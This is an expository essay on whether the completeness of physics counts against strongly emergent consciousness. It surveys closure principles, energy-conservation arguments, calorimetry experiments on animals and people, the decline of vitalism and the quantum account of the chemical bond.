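# Completeness of physics as evidence against strongly emergent consciousness

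## What the argument claims

The completeness of physics, also called the causal closure of the physical, is the thesis that physical causes determine every physical effect, or at least its probability. If it is true, nerve signals fully account for the contraction of a muscle, the motion of charged atoms fully accounts for the nerve signals, and nothing from outside physics contributes at any stage. Some philosophers and physicists think consciousness is an exception. On their view, a conscious brain has powers that its atoms and the laws governing them do not account for, and those powers affect how a person speaks or moves. The two views cannot both be right, and because they disagree about how matter moves, evidence can help show which is wrong.

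### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. In weak emergence, the ordinary kind, the higher-level behaviour is new as a description, but the parts and their laws fix it. John Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation, is an example. It has a grid of square cells, each live or dead, and one rule sets a cell's next state from its own state and the number of live cells among its eight neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rule contains nothing about gliders, yet applying it to each cell produces the glider's motion.

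Suppose instead that the cells followed the rule everywhere except inside a glider, where some cell that should die stayed alive. A player who had tested the rule only on scattered cells would predict the wrong future for every glider. The glider would be strongly emergent, because it would have a power that does not follow, even in principle, from the cells and their rule.

The step from cells to brains is short. According to Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, anyone who believes that consciousness is strongly emergent must hold that quantum field theory makes false predictions about, say, the electrons in a human brain. They sketch what a law of that sort would look like. In slightly simplified notation:

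$$a_i(t+\Delta t) = E^{\text{self}}[a_i] + E^{\text{int}}[a_i, a_j] + \sigma_i[a]\,E^{\text{new}}[a_i, a_j, b]$$

Here $a_i$ is the state of one particle. The "self" term describes how that state evolves on its own, and the "int" term describes the direct influence of other particles $a_j$, as in ordinary physics. The last term adds the influence of large-scale variables $b$ that the particles do not determine, multiplied by a switch $\sigma_i$ that depends on the state of the whole system. The switch is zero in an experiment on a few particles and turns on in something like a brain. Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to expect such a term and many reasons to doubt it, but they write it down to give defenders of strong emergence a definite proposal.

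They also consider a law with the switch but without the extra variables $b$, and they classify it as weak emergence because the particles' total state would still determine everything. This classification matters little for the evidence, because under either law an electron in a brain would move differently than the laws tested on small numbers of particles predict. A failure to find such motion is therefore evidence against both laws.

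Some believers in strong emergence don't expect particles to depart from the laws of physics. *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) takes the term from the philosopher David Chalmers and uses it to mean that the currently understood laws of physics cannot explain consciousness. An experience could be inexplicable in that sense even if every particle obeyed those laws. The usual illustration is the philosophical zombie, a creature that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experience. *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (2021) points out that if theories agree about the underlying physical events, they also agree about every measurement result, so no instrument can decide between them. Evidence that physics is complete therefore bears only on *dynamical* strong emergence, the kind that makes particles move differently from what the laws for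 particles predict.

### The argument in steps

1. If a conscious mind is dynamically strongly emergent, then some physical event in a conscious brain happens, or has a probability, that differs from what the laws for the brain's parts give.
2. The evidence indicates that no physical event in a brain departs from those laws in this way.
3. So a dynamically strongly emergent mind probably does not exist.

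The first step follows from the definition, so the argument depends entirely on empirical evidence, which can support its conclusion with some degree of confidence but not certainty. The physicist Sean Carroll defends the argument in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), but says nobody can know for certain that the known laws describe the particles in human beings. He asks only that anyone who proposes to modify those laws state the modification exactly and show that it is consistent with existing experiments.

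How confident the argument should make us depends on the probability, *d*, that the searches would have detected a departure from known physics if there were one. Their failure to find one multiplies the odds in favour of a dynamically emergent mind by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.9, even odds become ten to one against. The odds don't change if *d* is zero, however long the searches have gone on.

The philosopher Barbara Montero raises this worry in *Varieties of Causal Closure*. She has no evidence that a cat spends its nights in the alley behind her house, but she has walked there only by day, so her lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no cat. Similarly, a physiologist who looks only for bodily causes of bodily movements may lack evidence of mental causes because they haven't looked for them. This is a serious worry for the claim that no mental causes exist at all, but less so for the narrower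 claim here. To be dynamically emergent, a mind must move some ion or electron, and that movement would be a physical effect that could be found, just as a cat that knocks over the bins at night leaves evidence for the morning.

Informed people disagree about whether anyone has looked closely enough. The physicist Don Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, wrote after reading Carroll that there is "virtually no direct evidence" either way on whether the known laws fully describe conscious beings. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) reports "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" in undiscovered laws tied to consciousness, partly because William James's argument that consciousness must have effects still seems persuasive. Neither position involves a logical mistake. The people who hold them weigh the indirect evidence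 differently or start from different prior odds.

A better-known argument against interactionism, the view that a non-physical mind causes physical effects, also starts from completeness but goes further. As Lowe (2000) sets it out in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, it adds the premises that some mental events cause physical events and that those effects do not in general have two independent sufficient causes, as when a man is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. It concludes that at least some mental events *are* physical events. The argument against dynamical emergence needs neither extra premise and does not establish what consciousness is. In *What Physical Properties Are*, Spurrett (2001) similarly separates completeness from physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical or determined by the physical. Physics could be complete even if consciousness were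 something over and above the physical that had no effects.

### Completeness, stated exactly

David Papineau (2005) gives the standard formulation of the completeness of physics in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*: any physical effect that has a sufficient immediate cause has a sufficient immediate physical cause.

The word "sufficient" rules out physical causes that need help from a separate mental cause. Without it, the thesis would allow for a brain event that could move an arm only with the help of a mental push, since the arm's motion would still have a physical cause.

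The word "immediate" excludes causal chains that pass through a non-physical event. Suppose a brain event fully determines a mental event, which in turn moves the arm. The brain event is then sufficient for the movement, but only by way of the mental event. This case matters for emergence because many emergentists hold that the brain determines the mind. Their view allows every event to have a sufficient physical cause. It can still be dynamical, because the law by which the brain event leads to the mental event and then the movement may differ from the law that physicists have established for ions and electrons.

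The last clause limits the thesis to effects that have a sufficient cause, because in quantum mechanics some events have none. For example, nothing determines exactly when an atom decays. With only this limit, the thesis would not cover such events, and a mind could determine them without violating it. Papineau therefore extends completeness to probabilities, so that where physical causes do not fix an event, they fix its chance. A will that influenced whether a random event occurred would presumably change its chance, and so violate the thesis.

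Other versions of the principle ask for less or more. The table runs roughly from weak to strong.

| Principle | Formulated by | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause | Lowe | A mental link partway along the chain |
| A physical event has a sufficient physical cause at every time at which it has any cause | Lowe | A mental event simultaneous with the physical cause that produces it |
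| The chain of immediate causes behind a physical event contains only physical events | Lowe | A mental event that brings it about *that* one physical event causes another |
| Physical effects have only physical causes | Montero | Physical events with mental effects |
| The physical and the non-physical do not interact at all | Montero | A mind wholly cut off from the body |

Lowe objects that the weak versions are too weak to refute dualism and the strong ones go beyond the evidence. If physiologists found a sufficient cause in the brain 100 milliseconds before a movement, someone could still propose that a mental event at 90 milliseconds helps cause it. Lowe thinks it extravagant to insist that there is also a sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and at every instant in between, because nobody has observed one. Many apparently independent chains of neural events converge on a single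 movement, and he suggests that a mental event linking them would explain why the convergence is not a coincidence.

This is right about physiology, but physicists establish completeness by testing laws that relate the state of matter at one moment to its state at the next, not by checking each instant separately. If those laws hold in a brain, then what happens there at every instant has a physical cause or a physically fixed chance. The dispute is over whether the laws do hold in brains.

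The same test applies to Lowe's subtlest case, in which a mental event causes the *fact* that certain brain events produce a movement. If the known laws already lead from those brain events to that movement, the mental event changes no prediction. If they do not, there is a departure from those laws to look for. Lowe has shown that a dualist can accept a surprisingly strong closure principle, but not that a mind can redirect matter without causing such a departure.

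### What counts as "physical"

Completeness is only as clear as the word "physical", and the philosopher Carl Hempel found a dilemma in defining that word. If it refers to whatever current physics includes, completeness is almost certainly false, since physics is unfinished and physicists have added new fundamental kinds of thing before. If it refers to whatever a finished physics will include, nobody knows what the thesis means, and the finished theory might even include minds. Montero points out that if acts of consciousness turned out to be needed to explain quantum measurement, as the physicist Eugene Wigner once proposed, physics could include them and be complete, and a dualist would have no reason to object.

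Papineau defines the physical as whatever is neither essentially mental nor biological. This definition doesn't depend on a list of particles, so a newly discovered particle would count as physical, provided that physicists could describe it without mental or biological terms. Completeness is then the claim that every physical effect has causes that one could identify without using such terms.

Spurrett explains why the argument does not succeed by definition alone. One may stipulate that "physics" covers anything needed to fix the chances of plain physical effects such as falling stones and moving arms, which makes physics complete by definition. One may also claim that physics, so understood, contains nothing psychological. But nobody can stipulate both, so the combination is open to refutation. Spurrett, using an example from the neurophysiologist John Eccles, says it would be refuted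 if particles in the brain sometimes accelerated for no discoverable physical reason, in step with psychological states that one could identify independently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) raises difficulties for any negative definition of "physical". *Élan vital*, the life force of the vitalists, would be neither mental nor physical, so "physical" cannot mean only "non-mental". Papineau's definition avoids this problem by also excluding the biological. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, one property is both mental and physical, so the definition needs a word like "essentially" or "fundamentally". Even then, it fails in a far-fetched case, a world whose most basic properties are both mental and physical. This is a problem only for a definition meant to hold in every possible world, so it doesn't undermine an argument about actual brains.

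Papineau also mentions two stricter readings. The first limits the physical to things of the same general kind as present physics describes, spread throughout space and time and open to simple mathematical treatment. The second takes "physical" to mean microscopic, so completeness means that microscopic causes account for every microscopic effect. The choice of reading affects which evidence is relevant. Biologists' failure to find vital or mental forces supports the lenient reading. The microscopic reading excludes an unknown, nonmental law that operates only in very complicated matter, which the lenient reading does not.

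Anyone who defends the microscopic reading has to accept the horn of Hempel's dilemma that defines physics as current physics. According to Spurrett, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accepted it, holding that physics will change but not in ways that matter to the brain. Carroll makes a similar prediction with more precise limits in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, where he argues that experiments already cover the energies found in biology and chemistry.

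### The physics in outline

Carroll bets on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics (the known particles, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces) with general relativity for weak gravity. He takes the name from Frank Wilczek's *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) and treats the theory as an effective field theory, a quantum field theory meant to hold only for interactions below a stated energy, the cutoff.

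Locality means that a field at a point responds directly only to the fields and their derivatives at that point. An electron in a brain therefore obeys the same equation as an electron in a rock, and a distant neuron can affect it only through the fields at the electron's location.

Between measurements, a quantum state evolves deterministically under some version of the Schrödinger equation. Physicists call this evolution the unitary dynamics. A measurement yields one definite outcome at random, and the accompanying change of state is called collapse, which some interpretations treat as a real event and others deny. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, a complex number that the state assigns to that outcome. A mind that redirected matter would have to alter the deterministic evolution, the outcome probabilities, or both.

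## Energy conservation and measurements on living bodies

The oldest physical argument against a mind that moves matter appeals to conservation laws, under which the total of a quantity such as energy or momentum never changes in an isolated system. According to the argument, a mind outside physics that pushed on the brain would change these totals. How much a mind could do without changing them depends on which quantities are conserved, and physicists revised their views on that several times between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

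### What each law left for a mind to do

René Descartes thought that the total "quantity of motion" stays constant, and he measured it by multiplying each body's size by its speed. Because speed has no direction, turning a moving particle leaves the total unchanged. According to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Descartes believed that a mind could therefore turn particles in the brain, as a rider steers a horse. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* notes that historians disagree about whether Leibniz read him correctly.

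Leibniz argued that a mind could not even change the direction of a body's motion. In a passage quoted in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (Pitts 2019), he cites two discoveries made since Descartes, that Descartes had the wrong conserved quantity and that the overall direction of motion also stays constant. The modern version of the second discovery is the conservation of momentum, which is mass times velocity and so has a direction. Suppose a particle of mass $m$ is moving east at speed $v$ and a mind turns it north. Its speed and kinetic energy are unchanged, but its eastward momentum has fallen from $mv$ to zero and its northward momentum has risen from zero to $mv$. Unless something else recoils, the total momentum has changed. Leibniz concluded that the soul does not act on the body at all. He proposed that God had coordinated mind and body from the beginning, a doctrine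 called pre-established harmony.

Isaac Newton's mechanics again allowed for minds to affect matter. His second law determines how much a body accelerates under a given force, but it does not limit what forces exist. Newton himself had added gravity to the pushes of colliding bodies. A Newtonian could also add a force that acts only in living bodies or conscious brains, provided that each action had an equal and opposite reaction. Newton's laws did not require such a force to conserve energy.

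Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is not constant by itself, since a ball thrown upwards slows down. Hermann von Helmholtz added potential energy, which depends on position, and in 1847 he put the law that the sum stays constant into general mathematical form. A force fits this law only if it is conservative, meaning that any energy it gives a particle on the way from one place to another is taken back when the particle returns. A conservative mental force could therefore exist under this law, but not one that a mind switched on and off at will.

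The biologist Hans Driesch, who believed in a life force himself, explained Helmholtz's reasoning with an example that *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* quotes. If a life force could briefly suspend a body's gravity, a one-kilogram weight could rise ten metres without any energy input. It would then deliver about 98 joules as it fell under restored gravity. Repeating the cycle would give a perpetual motion machine.

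### Measuring the heat of dogs and men

Helmholtz's law made it possible to test whether a life force or a mind adds energy to a body or drains it. If either does, the energy that leaves the body will not match the energy from its food. Neswald (2010), in *An American Physiologist Abroad*, writes that Helmholtz and his circle had claimed since the 1840s that living organisms conserve energy, and that the physiologist Max Rubner finally proved it, at least for dogs.

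Lusk's *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition* describes how Rubner determined a dog's heat output in two independent ways. The first was a calculation from chemistry. Protein contains nitrogen, which leaves the body in urine and faeces, so the nitrogen in the excreta shows how much protein the animal has burned. If it has eaten no carbohydrate, the carbon left over after subtracting the protein's share comes from fat. Rubner had calculated that in a fasting animal each gram of nitrogen corresponds to 24.98 kilocalories of heat and each gram of carbon from fat to 12.3. He tried these figures on older data from a fasting man, whose 11.33 grams of nitrogen and 169.95 grams of fat carbon gave 283 + 2,091 = 2,374 kilocalories.

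The calculation had to allow for fuel the body does not fully burn. A hundred grams of dried muscle gives off 534.5 kilocalories in a laboratory calorimeter but only about 400 in an animal, with most of the difference lost in the urine and faeces.

The second way was direct measurement. The dog lived in a chamber that recorded its heat, while an attached apparatus analysed its breath. Lusk gives the totals for seven series of days, and the differences in the last column are calculated from those totals.

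| Food | Days | Heat calculated (kcal) | Heat measured (kcal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,296.3 | 1,305.2 | +0.7% |
| None | 2 | 1,091.2 | 1,056.6 | −3.2% |
| Fat | 5 | 1,510.1 | 1,498.3 | −0.8% |
| Meat and fat | 8 | 2,492.4 | 2,488.0 | −0.2% |
| Meat and fat | 12 | 3,985.4 | 3,958.4 | −0.7% |
| Meat | 6 | 2,249.8 | 2,276.9 | +1.2% |
| Meat | 7 | 4,780.8 | 4,769.3 | −0.2% |

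The measured and calculated heat differed by more than about 1.2 per cent only in the two-day fast. Over all 45 days, the measured heat was 0.3 per cent less than the calculated heat.

Atwater and Rosa reported the classic experiments on people in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* (1899). They built a chamber of roughly five cubic metres in which a man could live for days. Cold water in pipes carried off his heat, and the observers kept the air around the chamber at the temperature of its inner wall so that almost no heat leaked out.

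Atwater and Rosa first tested the chamber with known sources of heat. In one test, an electric current passed through a coil for more than seven hours and generated 1,253.1 kilocalories, of which the chamber registered 1,250.9. With a 4.2-watt lamp, the reading was off by about a fiftieth of a watt, or half a per cent. They then burned alcohol in the chamber, because burning it, like breathing, uses oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide and water vapour. In nine tests totalling 317 hours, they recovered on average 99.9 per cent of the expected heat, excluding a few measurements they considered unreliable.

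The man then followed a fixed diet for eight days and spent the last four in the chamber, mostly reading and sleeping. His food contained 2,717 kilocalories a day. Of this, 291 left in urine and faeces and 171 was stored as fat, while the body protein he lost supplied another 20, so he should have given off 2,275 as heat. The chamber measured 2,310, about a quarter of it carried off in water vapour. The measured total was 35 kilocalories a day, or 1.5 per cent, higher than expected.

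An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that a mind produced that surplus. A man pedalled a stationary bicycle connected to a dynamo, and the measured heat was 2.7 per cent below the calculated figure. Ordinary error is a more likely explanation than a mind that adds energy to a resting man and removes it from a cycling one, and there was plenty of error. For instance, Atwater and Rosa weren't sure how much heat it takes to evaporate water at room temperature, and the values they considered differ by enough to shift the resting man's total by about 7 kilocalories a day. They wrote that their results came reasonably near to demonstrating conservation in the human body but perhaps did not completely demonstrate it.

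Later work with the chamber showed closer agreement between calculated and measured energy. Lusk reports that Atwater and Francis Benedict studied three people for a total of forty days and found a daily average of 2,717 kilocalories by calculation and 2,723 by measurement, a difference of 0.2 per cent.

These measurements did not test hard thinking. The resting man did little mental work, and Atwater and Rosa listed the effect of mental work on metabolism among the problems still to be studied. A gap between the energy from fuel and the heat given off would be telling evidence of a mind outside physics if it grew when people thought harder. A rise in heat alone would not be, since a busy brain or a tense muscle may burn more fuel.

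### How small a push could hide

The resting man gave off heat at about 112 watts. For a body at 100 watts, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 1 watt, so a mind that added or removed less than 1 watt would go undetected.

One watt is an enormous amount of power for a nerve cell. Nerve signals depend on ion channels, protein pores in the cell's membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. Many of them open when charged parts of the protein shift within the membrane, which has somewhat less than a tenth of a volt across it. Moving one elementary charge through a full tenth of a volt takes $1.6 \times 10^{-20}$ joules, and moving ten takes $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$. At the higher figure, one watt could power about six billion billion channel openings every second. That is some 70 million per second for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, far more than a mind would need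 to control an arm.

Calorimetry would also miss some influences of any size. A conservative mental force whose energy gains and losses balanced within the day would leave the daily total unchanged, as would a mind that changed only the direction of particles and not their speed. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a mind that supplies the body with energy, but almost no evidence against one that only triggers bodily processes. The chance of detection, *d*, is close to one for an influence of several watts and close to zero for a nudge to a few thousand channels.

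### From conservation to completeness

Many philosophers have thought the measurements unnecessary because the law of conservation of energy seems to rule out a nonphysical mind, however weak or strong its effects. Montero disagrees, arguing that the law contributes nothing to the argument. To conclude that the mind is physical, its defenders need to assume that causes transfer energy to their effects and that anything with energy is physical. Since minds and bodies interact, the conclusion follows from those two assumptions without conservation.

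Koksvik, in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, replies with a version that does need the law. He calls a system e-closed if no energy flows into or out of it, and argues as follows:

1. Energy is constant in any e-closed system.
2. The physical world is an e-closed system.
3. If a non-physical mind changes a physical system, it changes that system's energy.
4. If something non-physical changes the energy of a physical system, the energy of the physical world does not stay constant.
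5. So a non-physical mind does not change any physical system.

This version needs no theory of how causes work. Koksvik imagines an omnipotent being that moves one particle in a brain by magic. Whatever the mechanism, the brain's energy has very probably changed, with no offsetting change elsewhere.

Koksvik defends the argument as valid and relevant but doesn't think it is decisive. The third premise fails if the mind only rearranges the brain in ways that leave its energy the same. He replies that few possible rearrangements do, so a dualist who relies on this exception must severely restrict how the mind can act on the brain. Conservation of momentum adds a further restriction, since it rules out a change in the direction of motion without an opposing change in momentum elsewhere, even when the energy stays the same.

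Papineau argued that conservation, together with the absence of any special mental energy, supports completeness. In *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, Sophie Gibb (2010) replies that this inference relies on two hidden assumptions. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy and momentum within a system without supplying some. The second is that something non-physical can help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a system or by redistributing it.

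Billiards shows why the assumption about redistribution is not trivial. When one ball strikes an identical stationary ball a glancing blow and no energy is lost, conservation of energy and momentum requires the balls to leave at right angles to each other. The direction of that right angle depends on where the balls touch and the force between them. A mind that rotated it by ten degrees would divide the energy and momentum differently between the balls without changing either total. But this would violate the law for the force between the balls, and usually conservation of angular momentum too. A dualist who rejects the assumption therefore avoids violating conservation of energy and momentum, but still predicts that matter will move in a way that conflicts with known physics.

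Gibb herself rejects the other assumption. *Physical Determinability* sets out her model in detail. In it, mental events are "double preventers", which stop something else from stopping a physical cause. For example, Kate wants to keep still, but she has a stronger desire to raise her arm and flick some hair from her eye. A neuron fires that will raise her arm. Her desire to keep still would have blocked the neuron's effect, but her stronger desire prevents this, and the arm goes up. The stronger desire acts only on the other desire, not on a neuron, so it does not need to supply or redistribute energy.

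The obvious objection is that the desire to keep still must be *able* to block a neuron, and if it ever did, energy or momentum would not be conserved. Gibb replies that the desire never does this, because an earlier event in the brain produces the stronger desire whenever the neuron is going to fire. But then the neurons and muscles do exactly what they would have done if Kate had no non-physical desires. Gibb accepts that science is likely to miss a mental influence of this kind.

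*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses the same idea to show that no set of physical truths can entail completeness. It describes a world physically identical to ours that also contains two ghostly substances, one disposed to stop billiard balls and another that always prevents the first from doing so. Every ball moves as physics predicts, yet the second substance is arguably among the causes of a ball's reaching the pocket. If that counts as causation, completeness is false in that world. This is a problem for completeness as a claim about causes, but it does not support dynamical strong emergence, which requires some particle to move differently from how physics predicts.

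### Why conservation in a brain cannot be assumed

Pitts's more basic complaint is that the conservation laws hold only under a condition that a mind acting on the brain would violate. He credits Averill and Keating with the best earlier statement of the point, in a 1981 article. They noted that momentum and energy stay constant *if* no external force acts. Interactionists believe that an external, mental force does act, so a change in the totals would break no law, just as kicking a ball changes its momentum and energy without breaking any law.

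Averill and Keating did not explain where the condition comes from. In the usual theories, which physicists derive from the principle of least action, each conservation law corresponds to a symmetry, a way of changing the description that leaves the laws the same. Energy is constant if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is constant if they are the same at all places. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved the general result in 1918.

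Pitts illustrates it with a body of mass $m$ that moves up and down under gravity. If its height is $z$ and its velocity $\dot z$, its energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot z^2 + mgz$$

Now let the strength of gravity, $g$, vary with time. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \dot z\,(m\ddot z + mg) + mz\,\frac{dg}{dt}$$

The bracket is zero because, by Newton's second law, the body's acceleration $\ddot z$ is $-g$. The energy therefore changes at the rate $mz\,dg/dt$, and is constant if $g$ is. If $g$ drops by 0.1 metres per second squared while a one-kilogram body is ten metres up, the energy falls by one joule. Driesch's life force, which turned gravity off and on again, is an extreme case of such a change in $g$.

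Pitts uses the varying $g$ to model how a mind would act on matter. It appears in the equation for the body's motion, but it has no energy and no equation of motion of its own. A person's decision to raise an arm happens at one time and place, so if it influences matter, the effective laws are different there and then, and energy and momentum are not conserved at that spot.

Noether also proved the converse, that if energy and momentum are constant everywhere and always, the laws are the same everywhere and always. Any mental influence would then have to be uniform throughout space and time. No human decision is uniform in that way, so the influence must be zero. Assuming that conservation holds in the brain is therefore almost the same as assuming that no mind acts there, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

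This reasoning also counts against dualists who hope to keep the conservation laws. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might prompt transfers of energy inside the body without adding any. Pitts objects that modern conservation laws are local. The energy in any small region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot J = s$$

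Here $\rho$ is the energy per unit volume, $\nabla\cdot J$ is the rate at which energy flows out of a point, and $s$ is a source, which is zero where conservation holds. If a mind took energy from one neuron and put it in another, with nothing crossing the space between, $s$ would be negative in the first neuron and positive in the second. Total energy would be conserved, but local conservation would fail in both neurons.

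The same equation implies that a small source inside skulls would not disturb energy conservation in refrigerators or stars. Pitts calls this "gentle failure", and it counters the philosopher Mario Bunge's warning that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if minds moved matter. For the same reason, successful tests of conservation outside brains, many of them on steam engines, carry little weight with a dualist. Even the calorimeter experiments are mainly evidence against a life force acting throughout the body. Descartes thought of the body as a machine, and would have expected the stomach and the elbows to conserve energy.

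The charge of begging the question defeats the claim that physics has already proved, without anyone examining a brain, that energy is conserved there. But the success of conservation elsewhere is still evidence. Nobody insists on a separate test for toothbrushes, and brains are made of the same kinds of atoms. Pitts replies that brains are a special case because philosophers have serious independent arguments for dualism, and none for exempting toothbrushes. The extrapolation to brains is therefore good evidence for someone who finds those arguments weak, and much weaker evidence for someone who finds them strong.

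Some dualists have claimed that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, frees them from the conservation problem, since it is unclear whether energy is conserved in that theory. Pitts thinks it makes the problem worse. In the simplest case, where the mental influence is a single number at each point of space and time, Einstein's equations are consistent only if that number is the same at all places and times, which again means that a human mind has no influence. This argument does not beg the question in the old way, because it does not assume conservation in the brain. However, Pitts leaves open whether the simplest case is representative.

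Most critics of the conservation argument don't deny that a mind acting on matter would have physical consequences. The abstract of *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* argues that the law of conservation of energy cannot refute interactionism, but that interactionism does imply departures from the laws of physics. It holds that these are best described as changes that the conscious self makes to the electromagnetic forces between particles. Pitts likewise expects that energy and momentum would not be conserved wherever a mind acts.

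Such an imbalance might be tiny. Pitts quotes the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who asks who knows how small the gains and losses in a brain might be, but adds that it is up to the interactionist to show that they could be small. Pitts doubts that direct energy measurements are the best way to look for them, because the formula for energy depends on the theory under test. He recommends checking whether matter obeys the theory's equations of motion, and regards detailed evidence from nerve cells as the right kind of evidence against dualism.

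## The disappearance of vital and mental forces from science

Newton's mechanics allowed his followers to add new forces. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, they came to recognise magnetic, chemical and adhesive forces alongside gravity, as well as vital and mental forces, which arose only in living bodies and sentient beings. The conservation of energy did not rule out vital and mental forces, but hardly any scientist believes in them now.

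Papineau treats the disappearance of vital and mental forces from science as evidence that physics is complete. In a passage from *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) that Gibb quotes, he concludes that completeness "by any normal inductive standards, has been fully established" by more than a century of research. Gibb distinguishes two arguments for this conclusion.

The *argument from fundamental forces* generalises from past cases. Forces that seemed peculiar to one kind of system have repeatedly turned out to result from a few basic forces that act everywhere, so a mental force would probably also result from them. The *argument from physiology* is that a special force, one that acts only in a certain kind of system, should leave some sign inside bodies, but researchers who investigated bodies in detail have found none.

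Either argument can fail without the other failing. The argument from fundamental forces assumes that brains resemble earlier cases such as magnetism and chemistry, and it could succeed even if nobody had ever examined a brain. The argument from physiology doesn't depend on those cases, but it requires researchers to have looked for vital or mental forces in the right places with sensitive enough instruments.

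### The Berlin physiologists

In the 1830s Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist in Berlin, taught that a vital force organises living matter. Some of his students tried to explain living things without it. Justin Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* repeats the story that the young Helmholtz signed an oath, in blood according to legend, that only the common physical and chemical forces act in an organism.

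The words come from an 1842 letter in which Emil du Bois-Reymond described a pledge between himself and Ernst Brücke, another of Müller's students. The rest of the pledge is less dogmatic than the famous line. Where the known forces could not yet explain something, the two men would either work out how those forces produced it or assume new forces of equal dignity, which also had to be reducible to attraction and repulsion. They were willing to add a force to physics if it could be treated the way physicists treated gravity.

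Du Bois-Reymond built galvanometers sensitive enough to detect the electric currents in a frog's nerves and muscles. Helmholtz cut muscles from frogs, made them contract, and found that contraction changed their chemical composition and warmed them by a fraction of a degree. Since no blood was flowing into the muscles, the heat had to come from the muscles themselves. In 1850 he also measured the speed of the nerve impulse, which Müller had thought nobody would manage to do.

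None of this refuted the vital force. The pledge was a research policy, and the experiments showed that it worked on the parts of the body the Berlin group studied. Du Bois-Reymond rejected special forces in the brain, but he also thought the policy had a limit. In an 1872 lecture he said that science would never explain how moving atoms give rise to consciousness, even if it could predict the motion of every atom in the brain.

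### Fermentation without cells

Louis Pasteur maintained that fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, was a vital process and not merely a chemical one. It was a good example for vitalists because nobody could separate fermentation from living cells.

In 1828, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, in the laboratory. This did not show that living cells make urea without a vital force, since they might make it by a different route. Pasteur was therefore consistent when he defended his view of fermentation decades later. Popular histories nonetheless often date the end of vitalism to Wöhler's synthesis, and the philosopher Moritz Schlick wrote that it refuted once and for all the idea that organic compounds need a special force to form.

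Eduard Buchner's 1897 experiment was more damaging to vitalism because it reproduced fermentation without living cells. He ground yeast with sand to break open the cells, pressed out the juice and filtered it. When he added sugar, the juice fermented. *The Completeness of Physics* (Spurrett, 1999) describes this as the isolation of an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Biochemists later found that the juice contained about a dozen enzymes that work in sequence.

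A vitalist could still reply that only a living cell can make the enzymes. Driesch based his case for a life force on embryos instead. In 1891 he shook apart the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He argued that no machine could do this, because half a machine does not rebuild the whole. Buchner's discovery had no bearing on embryos, and Driesch published his main defence of vitalism about a decade after it.

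Molecular biologists eventually supplied the mechanism that Driesch thought impossible. Each of the two cells carries a full copy of the embryo's DNA, and chemical signals from neighbouring cells affect which genes a cell uses. A cell that loses its neighbour receives different signals and develops differently. Papineau lists the discovery of DNA and advances in neurophysiology among the findings that made it hard to believe in special forces in living bodies. *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* (Montero and Papineau 2005) quotes the passage.

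Spurrett admits that defenders of special forces can always appeal to whatever remains unexplained. He thinks this has become steadily harder because physiologists established not only that energy is conserved but also that organisms run on known kinds of energy, such as heat, mechanical work and chemical energy, which convert into one another at fixed rates. A new vital energy would have to fit into energy budgets that already balance without it.

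### The chemical bond

Chemistry gave early twentieth-century emergentists a better example than life did. Broad called it the most plausible case of emergent behaviour, and he had good grounds in the physics of the time. The attraction between opposite electric charges explains why sodium and chlorine ions hold together in salt, but not why two identical, electrically neutral hydrogen atoms form a molecule, or why a third atom does not join them. In 1909 the chemist Walther Nernst thought it "reasonably certain" that nature contained non-electrical forces of attraction somewhat like gravity.

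Spurrett gives most of the credit for solving this problem to Niels Bohr's 1913 atomic model, though he concedes that it did not extend well beyond the simplest atoms. In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London made the first successful calculation of the bond in a hydrogen molecule by applying the new quantum mechanics to its two nuclei and two electrons. The only forces they included were the electric forces among these four particles.

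Let $a$ be the state of an electron around one nucleus and $b$ its state around the other. Because electrons are indistinguishable, the state with electron 1 in $a$ and electron 2 in $b$ must combine equally with the state in which they have changed places:

$$\psi_\pm = a(1)\,b(2) \pm a(2)\,b(1)$$

The energy of the pair is then

$$E_\pm = 2E_H + \frac{J \pm K}{1 \pm S^2}$$

Here $E_H$ is the energy of a single hydrogen atom and $S$ measures how far the two electron states overlap. $J$ is the ordinary electric interaction between the atoms, which on its own would bind them only weakly. $K$ is an extra term that appears because the electrons can change places. $K$ is large and negative at moderate distances, so the state with the plus sign has less energy than two separate atoms, and the atoms bind.

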